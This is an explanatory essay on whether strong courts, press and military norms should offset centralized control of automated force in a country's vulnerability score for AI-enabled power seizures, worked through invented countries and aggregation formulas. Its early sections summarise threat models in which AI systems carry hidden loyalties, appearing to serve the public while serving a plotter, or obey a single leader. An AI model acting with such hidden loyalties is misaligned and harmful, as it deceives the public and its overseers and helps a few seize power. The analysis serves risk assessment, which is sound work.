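# Whether strong institutions can offset centralized control of AI when scoring a country's vulnerability to a power seizure

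## What the score combines and what offsetting means

A country's vulnerability score would be a single number estimating how exposed the country is to a seizure of power, in which a small group, inside or outside government, illegitimately takes control of the state. It would combine several components, such as how well courts and legislatures restrain the head of government and how many people share control over armed robots and drones. Analysts could use the score to compare countries or to follow one country over time.

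If a score averages its components, good courts and a free press can offset one person's control of enough AI systems to take over the country. Whether they should depends partly on arithmetic but mostly on how seizures of power succeed or fail.

### What counts as an AI-enabled seizure

Political scientists disagree about who can carry out a coup. Powell and Thyne (2011), comparing earlier definitions, noted that one group of scholars counts only the armed forces as perpetrators, while a smaller group also includes civilians and even mercenaries. In their own worldwide coup data, Powell and Thyne use a definition between these two. They count illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive, and they consider an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

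That definition leaves out leaders who already hold office and outsiders who hold no public office, such as the head of an AI company. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), the researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups. In a military coup, senior officers typically send units to occupy key buildings and announce over the radio that they have won. In an executive coup, a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains, and it can be hard to name the day the old order ended. Davidson's example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. "Seizure" covers military coups, executive coups and takeovers by outsiders, and a seizure is AI-enabled when AI gives the plotters a substantial part of the means.

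Some writers worry about more than power seizures. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, distinguishes power grabs, in which people use AI to take control of existing institutions, from two slower processes. Some actors might become rich enough to bypass institutions, and most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs reserve their term for cases where a few actors severely disempower a majority of people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A junta that took one capital with drones and lost it a month later would have seized power without meeting that test. The narrower idea of a power seizure suits a country-level score, because the score concerns control of one state.

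The fullest account of why AI might make seizures more likely is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They consider AI systems that outperform top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and they name three risk factors. First, AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to a single leader, who would then need far fewer people to cooperate. Second, AI systems could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public while working for someone else. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, leaving their opponents with weaker ones. These factors reinforce one another. For example, exclusive access makes it easier to create hidden loyalties that outsiders cannot detect. They think the danger extends to established democracies, where coups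 have been rare. Their argument is a forecast, illustrated with scenarios.

### How an index turns components into one number

A composite index combines separate measurements into one score. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives ten steps for building one. Four operations matter most for offsetting: choosing the components, putting them on one scale, weighting them and aggregating them.

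The components should follow from a definition of what the score is meant to measure. The handbook's motto for this step is "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and it advises builders to start from what they want to measure, not from whichever data exist. The temptation to start from available data is real for a seizure score, because figures on press freedom are much easier to find than figures on who can give orders to a country's armed robots.

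The components then need a common scale. One usual method subtracts the worst result in the sample from a country's raw result, then divides by the gap between the worst and the best, so every component runs from 0 to 1. All the examples below use a safety scale like this, where 1 is safest and vulnerability is 1 minus safety. The end points determine how large a real-world change counts as a tenth of a point. According to the handbook, an extreme case can become an unintended benchmark for everyone else.

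The index's builders then choose weights, which they may make equal, derive from statistics or get from experts. The results can differ a good deal. In the handbook's worked example, a technology index, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights and second with weights taken from experts' pairwise comparisons.

Finally, an aggregation rule turns the component scores into one overall score. The commonest is the additive rule, a weighted average:

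$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here each $x$ is a component score, each $w$ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

Offsetting a loss in one component means improving another by enough to leave the overall score unchanged. Under the additive rule, a loss of size $d$ in component $i$ lowers the overall score by $w_i d$ points, and an improvement of $(w_i/w_j)d$ in component $j$ restores it. With equal weights, the gain must equal the loss, so a country that loses 0.10 on its press can make up for it by gaining 0.10 on its courts.

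Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna (2019) call this perfect and constant substitutability in *Step 6*, a set of Joint Research Centre training slides. "Constant" means that the exchange rate between components is the same whether the weak one is at 0.90 or 0.10. A geometric mean makes offsetting harder as the weak component gets worse, and a weakest-link rule, which sets the overall score equal to the lowest component, doesn't allow offsetting at all.

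The additive rule also assumes that the rate at which any two components trade off against each other does not depend on the levels of the rest. According to the OECD handbook, the rule is valid only if this holds. The handbook gives an example from ecology where it does not. Several acidifying pollutants acting together harm plant growth substantially more than the sum of their separate effects, so an index that adds them up understates the damage. Similarly, a free press might protect a country from a seizure much more when many people share control of armed force than when one person has it all. An additive score cannot reflect that difference. With equal weights, raising the press score from 0.90 to 1.00 adds 0.025 to the total in either case.

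### Countries A and B

Two invented countries make the problem concrete. Their scores rest on four components:

- **Limits on the executive:** how far courts and the legislature can stop the head of government.
- **Free press and civil society:** how freely journalists and independent groups can expose abuses and organise against them.
- **Professional norms in the security forces:** how firmly soldiers and police put the law above any one leader.
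- **Division of control over automated force:** how far a country avoids letting one person or small group direct enough automated force to seize power. Automated force means weapons, robots and security systems that can coerce people without a human soldier or police officer carrying out the order.

Institutional strength covers the press, professional norms and limits on the executive. Division of control is the opposite of centralized control. A country would score well on it by following Forethought's advice that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders might pass through several officials or need approval from several, and judges might be able to veto them.

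A plotter may need only a small share of the AI systems to seize power. In the interview with Filan, Davidson suggests that a tenth could suffice if they were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during the crisis. A score based only on the share of robots under one person's command could therefore badly overstate a country's safety.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the executive | 0.95 | 0.65 |
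| Free press and civil society | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Professional norms in the security forces | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Division of control over automated force | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| **Plain average** | **0.71** | **0.65** |
| **Minimum** | **0.10** | **0.65** |

In Country A, judges overrule the president, newspapers publish what they find, and officers take their oath to the constitution seriously, but one small group can direct most of the robots. Country B scores in the middle on every measure.

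The plain average makes A the safer country, with a vulnerability of 0.29 against 0.35 for B. Using the minimum instead raises A's vulnerability to 0.90 and leaves B's at 0.35, which makes B much safer. Both calculations use the same inputs, so the reversal comes entirely from the aggregation rule.

A scores 0.55 lower than B on division of control, but its advantages on the other components add up to 0.80, so A has the higher average. Even if A's control score fell from 0.10 to zero, the worst possible result, its average would be 0.69, still higher than B's.

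Index builders know this pattern well. The OECD handbook gives the example of one country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all of them. Their averages are equal, although life in the two countries would be very different. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna use the example of a monkey choosing its lunch. If the monkey went by the average, it would rank the most dangerous meal, which scores 1 for safety and 10 for taste, level with one that scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, since both average 5.5. It would also rank the dangerous meal above one that scores 5 for each.

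The average may still be right for Countries A and B, since offsetting is harmless or even desirable in some indices. According to the handbook, the choice depends on the builder's theory of the subject. For a seizure score, that theory has to cover how much strong courts, a free press and law-abiding officers still reduce a small group's chance of success once it can direct enough automated force to take power.

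### Why a heavier weight does not settle the matter

One response is to give division of control a larger weight. If it gets 0.40 and each of the other components gets 0.20, A scores 0.59 and B still scores 0.65, so B ranks as safer. Any weight on control above roughly a third also puts B ahead.

This changes how large a gain is needed to offset a loss, but it doesn't prevent offsetting. Fully offsetting a loss of 0.10 on control now takes a gain of 0.20 on the press instead of 0.10. A country with perfect institutions and a score of zero on control would get 0.60, close behind B, even though one person there could order the machines into the streets.

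People usually think of a weight as a measure of importance, which causes the confusion. In an average, the weights determine how much one component must rise to offset a fall in another, as both the OECD handbook and Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna stress. The handbook adds that index builders who want weights to express importance should use methods that do not allow offsetting.

A component can also have a small weight and still resist offsetting. Suppose a builder gives division of control a weight of only 0.10, but adds a threshold rule that caps the overall score at 0.20 for any country scoring below 0.20 on that component. Country A's weighted average would rise to about 0.84, but its final score would be 0.20.

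Whether a component's score is accurate is also a separate question. The 0.10 for Country A is a claim about who can command what, and it could be mistaken. Closer inspection might reveal a second set of officials who must approve every order, which would justify a higher score. The 0.65 for Country B could also be wrong, because hidden loyalties would not show up on a chart of the chain of command. Evidence about who controls what can correct either score, but a builder cannot use it to decide whether good courts make up for an accurate 0.10.

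Views on whether strong institutions can offset centralized control of AI can be divided into three. Few authors have defended any of them for a score of this kind, so each is partly reconstructed from the design of existing indices or from analyses of the threat. The first view is that strong institutions lower the risk of a seizure enough to make up for centralized control, so an average of the two is a fair summary. The second is that institutions help, but the same improvement in them makes up for less as control becomes more concentrated. The third is that a group that can direct enough automated force can seize power whatever the courts, the press or the officers do, so control alone should set or cap the score.

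## The view that strong institutions can fully offset centralized control

The case for letting Country A's institutions fully offset a small group's control of the robots comes mostly from general arguments for averaging and from one pilot index on a related subject.

### Institutions as a general buffer

People plotting to seize power must keep their preparations secret, and afterwards they must run a country whose judges may declare their orders void and whose officials may stop coming to work. Strong institutions can obstruct them at both stages, whether the plotter is a general, a president or the head of a company. Control over automated force matters most during the seizure itself. A defender of the additive rule can add that coups have been rare in established democracies, and that Country A's judges, who already overrule the president, might order the government to split up command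 of the robots.

That last argument supports offsetting only where a court might still order control to be divided. Where courts have already kept control divided, the control score is higher as a result, so an index builder who also cites that success as a reason to let courts offset a low control score counts it twice. Full offsetting requires that good courts protect a country as much after control has become concentrated as they would anywhere else.

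Institutions can also decay. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy worldwide, found that backsliding now affects well-established democracies, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"*. Nearly a quarter of the world's countries were backsliding in 2025. Such decay is a problem for any score that uses institutional strength, but it's worse for a plain average of these four components, because institutions make up three quarters of the weight.

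### The statistical case for averaging

Averages are easy to explain. If a country's score falls by 0.06, an analyst can point out that its press score fell by 0.24 and that the press carries a quarter of the weight. An essay on the website Integral World describes the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index as this kind of average, taken over five category scores. Some index builders avoid having to combine scores by publishing no overall score. International IDEA's *GSoD Indices Methodology v10* (2026) describes measures of several attributes of democracy in 174 countries, which are built from 155 indicators and not combined into a single index.

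Averaging also dampens measurement error. Suppose each of the four component scores is typically off by 0.1, and the errors are independent. Some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.05$$

The minimum does worse on this count. All four of Country B's true scores are 0.65, but the lowest of four noisy measurements will usually be too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, B's minimum will average about 0.55. Using the worst score therefore penalises some countries for random measurement errors.

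Averaging helps less if the errors are correlated, and they may be. If the same experts rate the courts, the press and the officers, a generous expert will raise all three scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the typical error of the average is about 0.08 instead of 0.05.

Averaging can also shrink real differences along with the noise. Country A leads B by 0.06 on the plain average, but the typical error in that gap is 0.07, even if the errors are independent. On division of control, B leads by 0.55, with a typical error of 0.14. Analysts could therefore be much more confident that B divides control better than they could be that A is safer overall.

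### Why crude linear models often predict well

The best evidence for simple sums comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) distinguishes "proper" linear models, whose weights make the prediction fit the outcome as closely as possible, from "improper" ones, whose weights are equal or come from intuition or chance. In one example, Dawes used test scores, grades and the selectivity of students' undergraduate colleges to predict how professors would later rate 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon.

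An equally weighted sum correlated 0.48 with the ratings. A sum with fitted weights correlated 0.38 when Dawes tested it on students who weren't used for fitting. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19, though he had that comparison for only 23 students. He also reported three other studies that compared equal weights with fitted weights on new cases. Equal weights did slightly better in two, which used the same students, and worse in the third, on psychiatric diagnosis.

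Dawes explained this by what other researchers had called a "flat maximum", meaning that weights that are roughly right give almost the same predictions as the best possible weights. According to Dawes, fitted weights may also need 15 or 20 observations for each predictor to beat equal weights on new cases. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later drew the same lesson, that an equally weighted formula is likely to predict new cases about as well as a regression.

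Fitting weights for a seizure score with four components would take 60 to 80 cases, and there is no record of AI-enabled seizures to fit them to. Dawes recommended improper models when nobody can measure the outcome but people have some idea which variables matter and in which direction.

He also described a case where people could not agree on the weights. In the 1970s, Denver was arguing over new police ammunition. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had ballistics experts rate bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. They weighted the three measures equally and found a bullet that did better than the existing one on all three, and the city council accepted it. Agreement is much easier when one option is better on every measure. Countries A and B each do better than the other on some measure, so their ranking depends on the formula.

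Dawes's results require that higher values on each variable predict better outcomes, whatever the values of the other variables. The true relationship can be nonlinear if a linear model approximates it. In one of his examples, experimenters gave ellipses a value by multiplying each pair of three features (size, eccentricity and greyness) and adding the products. An equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the true values.

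But a correlation of 0.97 still allows mistakes about lopsided cases. Under the same formula, an object scoring 1, 1 and 0 would be worth 1.00, and one scoring 0.6 on everything would be worth 1.08. The plain average puts them in the wrong order, at 0.67 and 0.60. If lopsided objects are rare, such mistakes hardly affect the correlation. Country A is a lopsided case, and an error in its seizure score would come where people most need a warning.

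The flat maximum also depends on how the components are correlated. Dawes noted that the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate 0.80 when $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, but he limited the general result to components that are not negatively correlated. If $X$ and $Y$ correlate −0.5, the two sums correlate only 0.50. Institutional strength and division of control could be negatively correlated if, for example, rich democracies automated their armed forces first. The choice of weights would then matter much more than it did in Dawes's studies.

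### A pilot index that averages

CORDA, a student group working on AI and democracy, released a pilot index in 2026 that comes close to a seizure score. It rates 27 countries on their vulnerability to AI-amplified democratic backsliding. CORDA grouped 29 AI-specific indicators and 88 general indicators of democratic health under five "drivers": economic inequality, the information environment, divisions within the elite, state capacity and polarization. It put the indicators on a common scale and took the arithmetic mean of the drivers. Higher scores mean less vulnerability. Denmark scored highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6.

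The top ten are all liberal democracies, and the ranking's builders suggest that resilient institutions plausibly give these countries a buffer. The ranking cannot test that suggestion, because about three quarters of its indicators measure democratic health. Healthy democracies would tend to score well even if their institutions did nothing to blunt the effects of AI.

The builders chose the arithmetic mean mainly for simplicity. They acknowledge that it assumes strong drivers can compensate for weak ones, and that rewarding balance would be just as defensible. The ranking almost always held when they varied how they filled in missing data, rescaled the indicators and set the weights. It did not hold when they used a geometric mean instead. New Zealand, for instance, fell from 10th to 19th because of its relatively weak score on polarization.

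This is roughly what one would expect from Dawes's work. Moderate changes in the weights make little difference to a ranking, so its stability under them does not support the assumption that strengths make up for weaknesses. New Zealand's fall does not show that the geometric ranking is better either, because some of the drop may reflect a poor measure of polarization. Polarization was the lowest-scoring driver in every country in the top two thirds of the ranking, and the builders found that its indicators agreed with one another much less than those of the other drivers.

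The index also only partly captures one of its builders' own ideas. They included general democracy indicators so that an authoritarian state would score lower than a democracy with the same level of AI capability, because a colleague's unpublished work had found that AI starts to threaten democracy at a lower level of capability in authoritarian regimes. An average can give such a regime a lower starting score, but it cannot make each further increase in AI capability lower the regime's score by more than it lowers Denmark's, as greater sensitivity to AI would require.

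The pilot's most important gap for a seizure score is AI inside the executive branch. Its state-capacity driver covers AI outpacing regulators, but not a head of state replacing officials who might refuse orders with loyal AI systems. The builders recognise that this could lead to an extreme concentration of power, but they found it hard to measure because the scenarios rest on strong assumptions about how governments will deploy the systems. Their index therefore has no component on which Country A would score 0.10. The index shows how much an average can depend on compensation between drivers, but it provides no evidence that courts can compensate for one group's command of automated force.

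### When a sum is the right formula

The formal name for the additive rule's assumption about trade-offs is mutual preferential independence. If $V$ is a country's overall safety, the rate at which component $i$ trades off against component $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial V/\partial x_i}{\partial V/\partial x_j}$$

and this ratio must stay the same when any other component changes. The OECD handbook calls this a very strong condition. A plain weighted average needs even more, because the ratio must also stay constant as $x_i$ and $x_j$ themselves change. A geometric mean does not need that, but it does need preferential independence, since its logarithm is a weighted sum. If the condition fails, neither formula is exactly right.

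Professional norms among soldiers are a good test of this view. Suppose a plot needs the help of several unit commanders and collapses if any one of them refuses. Each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, which better training would raise to 10%. If the plot needs twenty commanders, the training cuts the chance that all of them go along from 36% to 12%. If robots have replaced most of the units and the plot needs only two commanders, the chance falls from 90% to 81%, and if it needs none, the training makes no difference.

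The value of a free press might not fall as fast as the value of professional norms. Journalists might still uncover a plot that needs only two commanders, although small plots are easier to hide. How much press freedom it takes to make up for weaker professional norms would then depend on who controls the robots, which would violate the condition.

The problem would remain even if the courts, the press and professional norms all lost value at the same rate as control became more concentrated. The trade-offs among those three would stay fixed, but dividing control would restore more protection in a country with a free press than in one without, so the trade-off between control and the courts would depend on the press.

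A defender of the additive rule can fairly answer that few real indices meet the condition exactly, and that Dawes's models predicted well anyway. For countries that score between, say, 0.5 and 0.8 on everything, the trade-offs may shift so little that adding the scores does no harm. Adding becomes a problem when some scores are extreme. The handbook warns that when the condition fails, builders cannot easily work out the size or direction of the error. But if a seizure in Country A needs very few soldiers, an average probably understates its vulnerability, because it gives the country credit for a protection that has largely gone.

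### Raising the weight on control

Someone who accepts all this might still want to keep the average and give division of control more weight. Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries*, object, as the OECD handbook does, that weights in a sum set how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another, not how important each indicator is. They develop rules that do not let strengths offset weaknesses.

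The table shows how the scores change when control gets a larger weight and the other three components share the rest equally. Two more invented countries mark the extremes, one with perfect institutions and no division of control, and the other with perfectly divided control and no working institutions.

| Weight on control | Country A | Country B | Perfect institutions, no division of control | No institutions, fully divided control |
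|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.713 | 0.650 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.33 | 0.647 | 0.650 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.508 | 0.650 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.263 | 0.650 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

No single weight gives a low score to both the country with perfect institutions and no division of control and a country with divided control but no working courts, free press or professional norms. At a weight of 0.33, which just puts B ahead of A, the first country still scores higher than B. Lowering its score to 0.20 requires a weight of 0.80. At that weight, the second country scores 0.80, although its leader might face little resistance to a seizure using human soldiers.

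A builder can also change the weights without meaning to. Suppose she first averages the three institutional components into one score for institutional strength, then averages that score with the one for division of control. Both steps use equal weights, but control now counts for 0.50 instead of 0.25, and A's score drops from 0.71 to 0.51. As the handbook points out, equal weights for individual indicators can mean unequal weights for the groups they belong to.

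A component's stated weight may also differ from its real influence on the ranking. Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo (2011), in *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, measured how much each component contributed to two university rankings. In the Times Higher Education ranking, employers' opinions had a stated weight of 10% but accounted for about 24% of the total influence. The staff-to-student ratio had a weight of 20% and accounted for about 9%. These gaps arise because components that vary more between universities, or that move together with other components, have more effect on the final order. If most countries had similar scores for division of control, even a heavy weight on it would do little to separate them, and courts, press and professional norms, which probably rise and fall together, would dominate the ranking.

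Weights can express importance under other rules. Saltelli and colleagues describe one that goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet. It compares countries in pairs and gives the full weight of each component to whichever country does better on it, regardless of the size of the gap, so a huge lead on one component cannot make up for a loss on another. With equal weights, though, this rule favours A over B by 0.75 to 0.25 in the running example, because A does better on three of the four components. B would score higher only if control had more than half of the total weight. A's control score of 0.10 would count no more against it than a score of 0.64.

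## The view that institutions can offset it only in part

On the middle view, courts, journalists and law-abiding officers still protect a country where one small group commands most of the robots, but less than they would elsewhere. A score based on this view gives Country A credit for its institutions, but reduces that credit as control becomes more concentrated.

Anyone building such a score has to borrow formulas from indices of human development, disaster risk and gender equality, none of which uses a plain average for the whole calculation.

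### One family of averages

The plain average, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the generalized means or power means. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2022), in *A new class of composite indicators*, define the power mean of $n$ equally weighted components as

$$M_p=\left(\frac{x_1^p+x_2^p+\dots+x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p$ to 1 gives the plain average. As $p$ falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at $p=0$, but the result approaches the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores, as $p$ approaches 0. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum.

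For Country A, the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[4]{0.95\times0.90\times0.90\times0.10}\approx0.53$$

Country B stays at 0.65 for every $p$, because any mean of four equal numbers is that number. B is now the safer country, with a vulnerability of 0.35 against 0.47 for A.

The parameter $p$ also sets how much institutional improvement it takes to make up for a loss of control. For a small fall in the control score, the press score must rise by this many times as much:

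$$\left(\frac{x_{\text{press}}}{x_{\text{control}}}\right)^{1-p}$$

In Country B the two scores are equal, so the rate is one for one whatever $p$ is. In Country A the press score is nine times the control score, so the rate is nine for one under the geometric mean, but still one for one under the plain average.

Economists measure the ease of such exchanges by the elasticity of substitution, which is $1/(1-p)$ for this family. Suppose the control score halves and the press score stays the same. The exchange rate stays constant if the elasticity is infinite, as in the plain average, doubles if it is 1, and quadruples if it is 0.5.

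| $p$ | Rule | Elasticity | Country A's score | Press points needed per point lost on control in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain average | Infinite | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.58 | | 2.4 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | | 2 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 1 | 0.53 | 9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.30 | 81 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 0.10 | No gain is enough |

The ranking flips at a $p$ of about 0.58, so a fairly mild limit on offsetting is enough to put B ahead. This threshold depends on the scores. If A scored 0.20 on control instead of 0.10, the ranking would flip at about 0.18, and above a control score of roughly 0.23, A would rank as safer than B even under the geometric mean. If one group could still take over the country at a score of 0.23, the geometric mean is too lenient.

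The geometric mean handles two problems that the weighted average could not. With it, a free press adds more to the score where control is more divided. Raising the press score from 0.90 to 1.00 adds 0.014 to A's geometric mean, but would add 0.022 if A's control score were 0.65. The geometric mean also gives zero both to the country with perfect institutions and no division of control and to the one with fully divided control and institutions that score zero.

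Using a geometric mean also changes which reforms raise a country's score most. Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna give the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for either water or sanitation raises its plain average by 5%, but the geometric mean rises by about 4% for water and about 20% for sanitation. Similarly, raising Country A's control score to 0.20 would add 0.10 to its geometric mean, about seven times as much as raising its press score to the maximum.

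But the rule is equally strict about every component. A country with excellent courts, loyal officers, perfectly divided control and no free press would also score zero, which is hard to believe. One remedy is to let institutions offset one another fully and limit offsetting only between institutions and control. The European Union's Gender Equality Index has a similar structure. *An Italian Gender Equality Index* (Panebianco, 2025) describes it as taking plain averages of closely related indicators and geometric means at the two levels above. If an index averaged each country's three institutional scores and then took the equally weighted geometric mean of that average and the control score, Country A would score 0.30 and the country without a free press would score 0.82.

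Partial offsetting also makes the overall score less reliable than a plain average, because it depends more on measuring the weakest component accurately. If inspectors can only place A's control score between 0.05 and 0.15, the plain average varies by 0.025 across that range and the geometric mean by 0.14. Control over automated force is probably the hardest of the four components to measure.

### Subtracting a penalty for unevenness

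A builder can also keep the plain average and subtract something when a country's scores are uneven. The Mazziotta-Pareto Index, which takes its name from the two researchers who devised it, does this with the formula

$$m-s\times\frac{s}{m}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the country's component scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The fraction $s/m$ is the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread relative to the mean. Country A has a mean of 0.71, a standard deviation of 0.35 and a coefficient of variation of 0.50. The penalty comes to about 0.18 and the final score to about 0.54, almost the same as the geometric mean. B's scores are all equal, so it loses nothing.

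The resemblance does not hold everywhere. A country that scores 0.30 on each institutional component and 0.60 on control has a penalized score of 0.33. If it then spreads control much more widely and reaches 0.90 on that component, its penalized score falls to 0.30, because the added penalty for the wider gap between components outweighs the improvement. A seizure score should never fall because a country spreads control over its robots more widely.

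Panebianco uses a milder penalty to compare Italian regions, dividing the variance by twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With this penalty, the same country's score rises from 0.35 to 0.39, and Country A scores 0.64, just behind B.

Mariani and colleagues point out that the sign of the penalty must match the direction of the scale. The builder subtracts the penalty if high scores are good and adds it if they are bad. Using the wrong sign would reward imbalance.

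### Why the direction of the scale matters

The geometric mean has no sign to remind anyone of the direction. A builder could score each country's weaknesses instead of its strengths, with 1 as the most vulnerable. For the plain average this makes no difference, and A's vulnerability is 0.29 either way. The geometric mean gives the opposite verdict:

$$\sqrt[4]{0.05\times0.10\times0.10\times0.90}\approx0.15$$

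Country B gets 0.35, so A now looks much safer. A geometric mean lies closer to the low numbers than a plain average does, and on a vulnerability scale the low numbers are A's three strengths, rather than its one great weakness as on a safety scale.

Each version assumes something different about how seizures happen. Multiplying vulnerabilities suits a threat that needs every weakness at once, like a burglar who must get through a gate and then open a safe. One perfect barrier brings the risk to zero. Under this version, a country with perfect courts could not suffer a seizure even if one person commanded every robot in it, so institutions can offset more than they can under a plain average. Multiplying safety scores suits a threat that needs only one weakness, like a burglar who can enter a house through any unlocked door.

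The INFORM Risk Index uses both versions. It estimates the risk of humanitarian crises in 191 countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) develops it with UN agencies and other partners. Its scores run from 0 to 10, with 10 the worst. The JRC's *INFORM Risk Methodology* gives the final step as

$$\text{Risk}=(\text{hazard and exposure})^{1/3}\times(\text{vulnerability})^{1/3}\times(\text{lack of coping capacity})^{1/3}$$

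If any of the three is zero, the risk is zero. A country that never has tropical cyclones has no cyclone risk, however poor its people and weak its government.

One level down, the hazard and exposure score is calculated differently, because it combines natural hazards with human ones, such as war, and either kind alone can put a country in danger. Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek (2017), in *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report*, reverse the scores so that high means safe, take the geometric mean and reverse the result. A country with 8 for natural hazards and 2 for human hazards gets about 5.8. Without the reversals it would get 4.0, less than its plain average of 5.0.

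An audit of the index shows how easy it is to mistake which countries an averaging method favours. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, approve of the reversal inside the dimensions, but say the geometric mean in the final step favours countries with balanced scores. On a scale where high is bad, it favours countries with uneven scores. A country with scores of 2, 5 and 8 gets a risk of 4.3, while one with three scores of 5 gets 5.0.

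The auditors raised a second issue that would matter more for a seizure score. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so INFORM's builders rescale the reversed scores to run from 1 to 10 before averaging them. The auditors worried that this could blur differences between the countries most at risk, and they suggested starting the range at 0.1 instead. The change had little effect on INFORM, but it would have a large effect in the running example. A country with perfect institutions and no division of control gets a safety score of 0.51 with INFORM's floor of 10% of the scale, and 0.31 with a floor of 1%.

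Someone building a seizure score could easily copy INFORM's final step, treating centralized control as the hazard and weak institutions as the lack of coping capacity. Averaging the three institutional components into one would then give A a vulnerability of 0.27 and B 0.35. Those scores would be right if a group that commanded the robots still needed the courts, the press and the officers to fail before it could take power, but badly wrong if commanding the robots were enough by itself.

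Builders who prefer to work with vulnerabilities can still limit offsetting by choosing a $p$ above 1. With $p=2$, A's vulnerability is 0.46 and B's is 0.35. The Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator works this way, according to *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026). Its exponent also varies by country, so that countries with low overall achievement can offset less. That rule would not suit an index of vulnerability to seizures, because A has a higher average than B and so could offset more, when the middle view calls for it to offset less. The exponent would have to depend on the control score instead.

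### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over partial offsetting concerns the Human Development Index, in which the United Nations Development Programme combines life expectancy, education and income. The index was a plain average of three scores for its first twenty years, until the programme switched to a geometric mean in 2010.

Rodríguez, the head of research at the office that produces the HDI, explained why in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. A country that has just been through an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than it did before, but under the plain average, an improvement in health counts the same however bad health has become.

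Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, agreed that the old assumption was dubious but objected to what replaced it. An index that combines income with life expectancy implicitly sets a price on a year of life, which is the extra income that would make up for losing it. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculated this price for each country. In Zimbabwe, the poorest, it was $0.51, so a policy that cut life expectancy by a year but raised average income by 52 cents a year would have improved the country's score. In the richest countries the price was about $9,000. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed only 460-fold. The switch to the geometric mean had lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

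The cause is the rate at which a gain in one component offsets a loss in another, which is also what makes the geometric mean attractive. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero, so a few extra cents were a large proportional gain, enough under the formula to offset a large loss in health.

A seizure score would have the same problem, because a small gain in the weakest component can offset a large loss in a stronger one. If Country A raised its control score from 0.10 to 0.20, its press score could fall from 0.90 to 0.45 without changing the geometric mean. One group might still be able to take over the country, which would have lost half of the protection that journalists provide.

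Rodríguez replied that Ravallion had misread the numbers, because the index measures people's capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to live the lives they value, and not the value of a year of life. Extra income adds almost nothing to those capabilities in a rich country, so its contribution in a poor one looks enormous by comparison. He also argued that the new formula had hardly changed the overall results. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's, compared with 64.1% under the old formula. Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011) later defended the index at greater length in *The HDI 2010*.

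Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, had already answered the first of these points. He argued that every composite index has trade-offs, and that anyone who cares how far one component can substitute for another cares about trade-offs by definition. He preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also limits substitution but has trade-offs he found easier to defend. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the Review of Income and Wealth, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but less sensible rankings.

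Ravallion seems right that index builders should state their exchange rates, and this matters more for a seizure score. Rodríguez could say that his index expresses a conception of development, but the exchange rates in a seizure score are predictions about how much each component lowers the chance of a takeover, and those predictions can be false. A builder who chooses the geometric mean should be ready to say that doubling a control score of 0.10 makes up for cutting press freedom by half.

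### Thirteen methods on ten invented countries

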